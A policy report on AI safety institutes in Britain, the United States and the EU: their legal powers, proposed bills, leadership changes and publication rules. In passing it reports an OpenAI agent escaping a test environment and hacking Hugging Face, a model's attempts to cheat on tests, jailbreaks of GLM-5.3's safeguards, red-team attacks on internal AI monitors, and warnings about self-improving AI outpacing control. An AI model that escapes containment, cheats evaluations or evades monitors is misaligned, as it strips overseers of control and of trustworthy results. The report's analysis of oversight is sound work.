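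| S. 3952 | Create a NIST centre for voluntary standards and tests | Introduced on 26 February 2026, with no further progress by 1 May |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Create a federal framework for frontier AI | A supporter sought a committee vote in September 2026 |
| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Let the department shut down dangerous AI systems | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Address catastrophic risks from AI | Announced in October 2026, not yet a bill |

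The AI Security and Innovation Act has the clearest support, having passed committee unanimously. It would authorise more money for CAISSI and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI). Roll Call did not report that the bill would give the institute any new power to make developers cooperate. On the same day, the committee approved a bill for NIST to track AI vulnerabilities and flaws through a programme that would also be voluntary.

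According to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, Senator Todd Young's bill, S. 3952, would create a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation inside NIST, extend NIST's authority to hire technical experts until 2035, and protect confidential data that companies supply. These provisions would be useful, especially for hiring, but the standards and the testing would stay voluntary.

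The draft Great American AI Act goes further. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the committee's bill, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would codify CAISSI, add safety provisions for frontier models, and give licensed private auditors a role. It would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would give up existing or future rules in exchange for an untried federal system. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

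Licensing auditors is a lighter form of control than licensing models. An auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to be careful, but a good audit doesn't by itself stop a bad release. Assigning auditors to developers, as in the clearinghouse proposal, would make the auditors more independent. Private auditors could probably take over routine checks of safeguards or security, but they would find it harder to judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, because some of the necessary knowledge is secret.

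The FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Its supporters wanted to strengthen it after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models, Kelley reported in August (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

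The same incident prompted a bipartisan bill that would grant a much stronger power. The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The word "capable" is a problem because it covers anything a system could do, however unlikely anyone is to use it that way. Shutting down every system capable of serious harm might mean shutting down most frontier models.

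Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, announced her framework on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The framework sets out what she wants a law to do, but it still has to be written as a bill. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also working on a bipartisan safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Thune leads the Republican majority, so a bill he supported would have a better chance of a vote than most.

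Supporters of any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress, which will have many more Democrats. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to investigate AI companies more actively. WilmerHale advises those companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check, for instance, that each is consistent with what they tell regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible advice for a company, but it could weaken voluntary testing before Congress has put anything in its place.

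### Britain's plans for legislation

Britain came close to proposing an AI law in January 2025, when the government agreed that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the expected bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't manage day to day.

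By July 2025 the government sounded less keen. When a member of parliament asked whether it planned to give UK AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (UK Parliament). Under that approach, a medical regulator would check an AI tool for diagnosing patients. The approach works less well for a frontier model's ability to hack computers, because that ability isn't limited to one use or one regulator's remit.

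The UK government said on 12 October 2026 that it will explore extending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI systems that escape human control (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government will also look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident.

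Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, wrote that the bill would be amended, but the Cabinet Office promised only to explore amendments. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. She added that companies would also have to monitor their agents to notice the incidents they need to report.

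None of the announced measures would let UK AISI demand access to a model or block its release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, but they are not currently legally bound to follow that instruction.

In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The comparison is good and supports a stronger law than Narayan announced. The Factory Act of 1833 gave those inspectors the right to enter a mill, whereas UK AISI's experts still need a developer's permission to examine a model before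 its release.

Two parliamentary committees want stronger legal powers over AI. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, require evidence of safety before release, control how developers use models internally, or halt a deployment. The government usually replies to such reports within two months, so its response is due in January 2027.

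According to press reports cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked frontier developers in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days and began testing models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The request may help explain why Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1 before its release that month.

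A British law might not have prevented this. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, as the committee acknowledges. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that could not satisfy both that law and the White House might delay its British launch. Such a law wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. UK AISI would need an agreement between the British and American governments, as well as a statute, to see such models.

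### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

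These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

Suppose the AI Office doubts Halden's claim that Tern's safeguards are good enough. Under Article 91, the Commission can require Halden to hand over its test records and any other information needed to check whether it is obeying the law. Under Article 92, the office can do its own evaluation of Tern if those documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Halden would have to provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

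If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask Halden to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may talk to Halden first, and if Halden offers to make suitable fixes, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

Although the Act calls these demands requests, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that refuses them, withholds access to a model or supplies misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or, if the company's worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

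A fine on this scale could change a large developer's decision. In the example from an earlier section, a four-week hold cost the developer $20 million and saved it $7 million, so it was $13 million better off releasing the model at once. If Halden's annual turnover is $10 billion, its maximum fine is $300 million. Halden would then do better to accept the hold if it thought refusing carried more than about a 4 per cent chance of that fine (13 ÷ 300). For a small company with a maximum of roughly $15 million, the chance would have to be more than about 87 per cent.

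A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before the AI Office finished evaluating it. A recall can't delete copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Act applies to models on the market, so it generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal research.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under these powers so far. This is weak evidence of how it will use them, since they were four months old in early December 2026 and a case would normally start with private requests for documents. The powers may already have some effect, because a developer that knows the Commission can demand its test records has a reason to keep better ones.

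### Lessons from two transport agencies

Two American transport agencies show what a safety body can do with and without the power to give orders. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-testing agency from the first section, writes binding standards but doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. NHTSA then buys and tests cars and investigates reports of defects. It can order a recall and fine a company that breaks the rules.

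An institute could become a regulator without licensing every model. Car regulators can work this way because owners can take a faulty car back to a garage. The approach would also suit a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can add a filter or switch the model off. It wouldn't suit an open-weight release, because the developer can't do either to copies that people have already downloaded.

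NHTSA also gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars. The ratings don't oblige a manufacturer to change anything, but buyers can use them to compare cars by name. UK AISI could publish more safety results by name without any new law. Its Trends Report leaves out the names of models and companies, so a business choosing between two AI products can't use it to find the safer one.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil plane crashes and other accidents, but it can only recommend changes. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. At first sight, this is strong evidence that a technically respected body doesn't need the power to give orders.

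But the NTSB has other legal protections and powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. A statute guarantees its existence. It can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, and its investigators can examine and test the wreckage. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. Many of its recommendations also go to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can turn them into binding rules for airlines and aircraft manufacturers, so a company that expects a rule may act before it is issued.

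An AI institute would probably justify a much larger budget if developers acted on the same share of its findings, 80 per cent. In the previous section's example, the extra funding paid for itself if developers acted on about two thirds of the extra findings.

But the NTSB's rate includes every recommendation that is eventually adopted, even if that takes decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board recommended automatic systems that could stop a train before a crash. Congress didn't require them on the main railway lines until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A developer that plans to release a model in six weeks has to act on a finding within days, so an AI institute couldn't expect developers to adopt 80 per cent of its recommendations in time without a legal deadline.

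The NTSB's statute also bars anyone from using the board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it less risky for companies to cooperate with its investigators. Parliament or Congress could protect an institute's reports on AI incidents in the same way. People who suffered harm could still sue, but they would have to gather their own evidence. The British plan to review serious incidents and near misses would be a good place to try this.

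### Codify the tester or make it a regulator?

Writing an institute into law is the easier change to win, as the unanimous committee vote on CAISSI shows. It would help recruitment, because people are more willing to leave a well-paid job for an institute that will still exist in five years. It would also make it harder for a future president to close CAISSI quietly. But a law that listed exact tests in 2024 would have been outdated by 2026, so the statute should define the institute's purpose and let its scientists choose the tests.

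Establishing the institutes by statute wouldn't have changed the outcome of most of the disputes described earlier. Even if an act of parliament had created UK AISI, Anthropic could have released Fable 5 while the institute was still testing the model's safeguards. American officials could still have imposed export controls without giving much weight to CAISSI's findings. A statute protects an institute's ability to test, but these disputes were about access, time and what happened after the test.

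Making the institute a regulator would address those problems, but it would also change how the institute tests. If it blocked a model, the developer could challenge the decision in court, and the developer's lawyers would want to see the questions, the scoring rules and the failed runs. The institute has good reasons to keep some of these secret. It might also become slower to share early findings. UK AISI sent Anthropic useful interim results on Fable 5 after a few days, whereas a regulator might wait until it had a case that would survive an appeal. Developers could also become less open, as an earlier section explained.

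ControlAI, a campaign group, thinks Britain should accept such drawbacks and make UK AISI an independent regulator that licenses frontier developers. Its argument is strongest for models that could cause irreversible harm, but its proposal would have one organisation both test the models and make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a similar concentration of authority under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies make the final decision.

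For Britain and the United States, it seems better to separate testing models from the power to delay their release. The institute would have the right to examine models and relevant documents for a fixed period, and the developer would have to answer its findings in writing before release. A minister or another regulator could then order a short hold, with published grounds, a time limit and a right of appeal. Scientists could keep reporting tentative results because they wouldn't be the ones ordering the hold.

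A fixed period would have given UK AISI time to finish testing Fable 5. A duty to answer would have made OpenAI explain what it planned to do about GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat. The US government has already shown that it can stop a model through export law, so it mainly lacks a fair procedure. If it had been required to publish its grounds and decide within a time limit, Anthropic would have known in June what to fix and when to expect a decision.

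Institutes would need their powers earlier for open-weight models than for models that stay on a developer's servers, because releasing the weights is irreversible. The right of access and the power to order a hold would both have to apply before the developer published the weights. The Commons committee lists safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap. Neither Britain nor the United States could easily enforce such a rule against a company in Beijing, but both could apply it to developers at home.

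## Who directs an institute, and who sees its results?

An institute's independence depends on who can overrule or dismiss its testers and on who may read what they find. A legal right to examine models wouldn't protect the testers from their own government. A tester can also have one kind of independence without the other. METR, the private evaluator, doesn't answer to any minister, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's best evidence the public could read. CAISSI had trouble with both in 2026, when it lost two directors and administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing some of its work.

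### CAISSI's changes of leadership in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Four days is too short to test a model, so officials were hardly punishing him for a result. A deputy could have handled Anthropic's models to address the reasonable concern about a former employee judging them. Removing Burns may put off other candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

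Chris Fall replaced him. In early May the institute expanded its testing agreements with companies, which Fall said would help it "scale our work in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed the details of its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website. Transformer's sources said that testing continued, so the removal mainly stopped outsiders from looking up which companies had agreed to it.

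In June, administration officials reportedly told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the president's new executive order on frontier models. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that Gizmodo summarised in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the institute resume publishing research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and make businesses aware of unsafe Chinese models.

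Fall left in July, after about three months. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had reportedly ousted him. ABC News also reports that he resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the institute's acting director and still held both jobs in early November.

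In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures, the missing web page and the blocked reports. Five Democratic senators had already written to six senior officials on 3 August to ask who was responsible for judging a model's risk and what roles seven named government bodies played (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Members of Congress shouldn't have to ask who is responsible two months after the government forced a leading model offline.

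The White House became more directly involved in October. It planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Reuters summary of an article in The Information. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Because the institute still officially belongs to the Commerce Department, an informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to tell who gave an instruction.

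### Which reports stopped?

NIST lists three assessments of Chinese models from after the institute reportedly stopped publishing its research, so the Associated Press's November account of a halt was too broad. They are shown here with an earlier assessment for comparison.

| Model | Published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, adoption and Chinese Communist Party narratives |
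| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | General and cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Cyber abilities |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | Cyber abilities |

Under its new name, the institute has also published a guidance document on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the draft guide to measuring uplift.

NIST's list contains no 2026 report devoted to an American model. The halt may have prevented new reports, but the institute hadn't been publishing them regularly before June. Its last full assessments of American models were the joint tests with Britain in late 2024.

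CAISI still publishes some results for American models as comparisons, as in the GLM-5.2 report it released five weeks after the Journal's story. But the public lacks the institute's own judgement of a new American model and its safeguards.

Results on propaganda have also disappeared from the latest reports. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The GLM-5.2 report includes no such results, although President Trump's AI Action Plan told the institute to study such narratives and publish evaluations "as appropriate". CAISI's current task list at NIST still includes "malign foreign influence". Officials may have withheld the results, or the staff may not have run the tests.

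Bad publicity about Chinese rivals would benefit American technology companies, so this omission doesn't look like a simple case of officials suppressing findings to please them. The reports may be narrower partly for practical reasons. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

Either the June order exempted Chinese models or officials had relaxed it by mid-July, but they have not said which. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House gave no starting date when it finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. If the pause was meant to last until the framework was in use, outsiders can't tell when it should have ended.

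By early December, 11 weeks had passed since the GLM-5.3 assessment. The institute had also gone several months without a new model assessment before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, so this gap isn't evidence of another halt.

The public reports are useful partly because they let readers check what companies write about each other. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, and they reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They could also point to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Readers have no recent public assessment of this kind for checking an American developer's claims about its own unreleased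 model.

### Political pressure or more influence?

ABC News reports that critics of the move towards the White House fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

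Others think the move could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. An unnamed White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. This is plausible, since people close to the president largely shaped the decision on Fable 5, and testers who work with them are more likely to be heard.

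But the White House had apparently been involved for some time. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute around April. The official may have wanted to spread the blame, but if the account is right, the two already shared responsibility for the institute when it reportedly had to stop publishing and had little say over Fable 5. Its annual appropriation stayed at $10 million. This gives little reason to expect that moving closer to the White House will be enough to increase the institute's influence.

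It is also unclear whether CAISSI's officials will work with the people who coordinate AI policy. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority. Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among the four. Staff could therefore answer to the White House and still be one step removed from the officials coordinating AI policy.

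There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result, but officials can also exert political pressure by choosing which models the institute tests, delaying a report until it no longer matters, or appointing a director who won't challenge them. Staff who expect the White House to read a draft may soften it without being asked. A critical public report on an American model would be good evidence that testers can speak freely under the new arrangement.

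Some members of Congress have considered moving the institute out of NIST. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of the move, and that some lawmakers have discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. They worry that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth conflicts with careful testing. But other departments have conflicts too. The Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the military is a potential customer for their models. The president also appoints the head of each of these departments, so a move wouldn't by itself protect the testers from White House pressure.

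### What needs to stay secret?

Some secrecy is necessary. If a hacking test uses an unpatched software vulnerability, publishing the test reveals it to criminals. Even a score may help an attacker choose which open-weight model to download, although defenders can use the same score to learn what to prepare for.

The June executive order goes further by classifying the whole benchmarking process for hacking ability. According to Budd's letter, the order also lets the NSA director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning enough to check the result.

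The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the NSA director both set and apply the standard because no outside expert could catch mistakes. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help design the benchmarks, but they are also government bodies, and their involvement doesn't let anyone outside government repeat the test.

Even experienced testers make mistakes. UK AISI once built a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve, and CAISI found that a scoring program had given models credit for crashing a server. The institutes caught both errors themselves. A classified test could contain similar errors, and far fewer people would be able to look for them.

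Governments can keep test questions secret and still publish other information about the tests. CAISI keeps its PortBench software test private but publishes a description of it and each model's score. UK AISI publishes how open-weight models perform on its hacking tasks. The NSA could explain in general terms what a covered model can do, how many tests it used and how it handles uncertain results, without describing any exploits. The five senators asked for something similar, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

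Budd thinks the NSA and CAISSI should work together, and their abilities do complement each other. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack computers, while CAISSI works with companies and outside researchers. CAISSI's official task is to lead "unclassified evaluations", so it could publish its findings while the NSA handled the most sensitive tests. If unclassified results contain a company's trade secrets, CAISSI should remove those details and publish the rest.

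### Private evaluators depend on developers

A private evaluator avoids some of these problems because no president can dismiss its director. But it depends on the developer for access and usually has to accept limits on what it can publish.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows both the benefits and the drawback. METR had access to internal data that no outsider could have collected. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR could not publish most of its strongest evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it.

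The redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement, but METR was still able to publish a conclusion awkward for Anthropic and tell readers that important evidence was missing. It also wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. CAISI published no comparable notice about the June halt, which people learned of from unnamed sources in a newspaper. Redactions do less damage when readers know about them and the evaluator can explain how much they matter.

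A government institute could also check the hidden evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. It could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion. If METR and the institute disagreed, readers would at least know that the conclusion was disputed. This would work only if the institute were free to publish its opinion.

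Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak openly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI told the Associated Press that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

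Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company has to protect its secrets, and sharing them with a safety evaluator doesn't excuse a breach. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to answer an evaluator's questions. The three researchers warned that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged disagreement over safety.

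Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation begins, which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share. An employee who followed those rules would have a clear defence. A law could also protect such conversations, because a company can rewrite its own policy when a finding is inconvenient.

### Proposals for independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Several already work on AI and cybersecurity and have secure buildings and suitable staff. They also don't need money from the developers whose models they would test.

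This would be a good way to find technical errors in classified tests, though it would take more time and money. It would do less to protect testers from political pressure. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, and the centres already work closely with the agencies whose judgements they would check. A centre that relied on the department for its next contract might hesitate to contradict it. Giving the same models to two centres with different sponsors would help, as would letting each publish an unclassified summary without the department's approval.

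The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a clearinghouse that would assign private auditors to developers. It prefers this to relying on independent agencies, partly because of two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. After *Slaughter*, a law that protected CAISI's director from dismissal might not survive in court, so codifying the institute could preserve it but leave its director open to dismissal.

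The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president might be able to control it in the same way. But to influence a particular finding, officials would have to put pressure on a private auditor as well. They could still try to send a favoured company to a lenient auditor, though assigning auditors by lottery from a list of qualified firms would make that harder. The larger weakness is that the fee scheme would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

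The administration may prefer to let industry regulate itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow developers to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could help companies share information about attacks quickly, but it would be a poor substitute for an independent tester because developers could choose its leaders and decide what it published. Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

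Fixed publication rules would cost less than any new organisation. An invented example shows how much difference a simple list can make. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious problem. An institute tests 50 models, including ten of those 20, and detects the problem in all ten. It publishes all 40 clean results, but officials suppress five of the ten bad ones.

| | Models | With a serious problem | Share |
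|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| No report | 55 | 15 | 27% |

The published reports make the problem look about half as common as it is. Readers can infer very little from a missing report, because most of the 55 models without one were never tested. If the institute also had to publish the names of all 50 models it had tested, anyone could see that five reports were missing. In this example, the five models with missing reports all have a serious problem. In practice, some reports would be missing because they were late or contained real secrets, but officials would have to explain each gap.

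If staff tested a model before its release, a workable rule could require the institute to name the model within a week of release and publish a summary within 30 days. An official who wanted to withhold the summary would have to sign a written reason and send the full report to the relevant committees of Congress. The institute would have to record any change that an outsider requested. Those committees could then compare the testers' version with the published one.

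CAISI could start publishing the list of tested models without a new law, if the administration allowed it. But a statute would be safer, because without one the Commerce Department could take the list down as easily as it removed the testing agreements in May.

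## How does the UK institute compare with those of other countries?

UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than most of its counterparts, but it gets to test models that they don't. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its larger budget is part of the reason, as are its close ties to AI companies, the intelligence services and Downing Street.

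### How UK AISI gained influence without powers

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star. They told Sunak that the pace of progress had surprised even them. So the leaders of the three companies whose models the institute would most need to access were paying attention to the project before it had any staff.

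In April 2024 the British and American institutes formally agreed to share access to models and test them together. UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco that spring, expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. By July 2026 its staff were also running test attacks on the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI, which requires much more trust from the companies than lending the institute a model for three weeks.

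AI companies get free help from UK institute staff they would like to hire. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Others came from universities and the intelligence agencies. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so he gave up a large gain by selling.

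UK AISI's main link to the intelligence services is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Adam Beaumont, who led UK AISI until 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. UK AISI and the NCSC have studied whether companies could handle reports of jailbreaks as they handle reports of software bugs, and how defenders can use frontier models. Through the NCSC, UK AISI's findings can also reach the people who protect hospitals and banks, whether or not a developer acts on them.

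Ministers have passed on similar warnings. In April 2026, the month UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, the letter *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before. The timing suggests that the tests helped prompt the letter, although the NCSC would have had its own reasons to want one.

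The institute's most direct link to power was Jade Leung, who until the end of September 2026 was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was giving up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Henry de Zoete, the institute's present director, previously advised Sunak on AI.

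Someone in a dual role like Leung's can take a worrying result to the prime minister without going through several layers of officials. But Leung's work in Downing Street also included economic growth, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Someone who has to attract AI companies to Britain has a reason to be lenient with them, though there is no sign that this affected any test.

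The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In practice, the centre of government has become more involved. The Cabinet Office answers questions about the institute, and Narayan now attends Cabinet. By September, Narayan was in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to a parliamentary letter, so the website may be out of date.

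### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's influence on ministers was clearest at the end of November. On 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by the institute's two directors, set out the growing risks from AI. The next day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

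The directors were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. According to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

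The directors were "highly uncertain", but their central judgement was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) also quotes them as saying that they knew of no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and as warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

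Burnham read the central judgement to the MPs almost word for word, and asked the institute to publish the letter. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would rest on four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
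- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

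This is among the clearest cases of a testing body shaping what a head of government says, though the letter itself probably didn't cause the announcements. A government can't plan a Cabinet committee and a G20 programme overnight, so the institute probably influenced the government through earlier conversations, and the letter made the case in public. Burnham also had other reasons to act. The week before, hackers had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, apparently with the help of AI. There had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, a day before the date on the letter.

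The evidence behind the letter is uneven. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the directors cited UK AISI's estimates of how quickly the length of hacking tasks AI can complete is doubling. These estimates are only indirect evidence about whether AI can take over AI research, and the institute doesn't see how companies train their models. METR was better placed to judge because it examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn.

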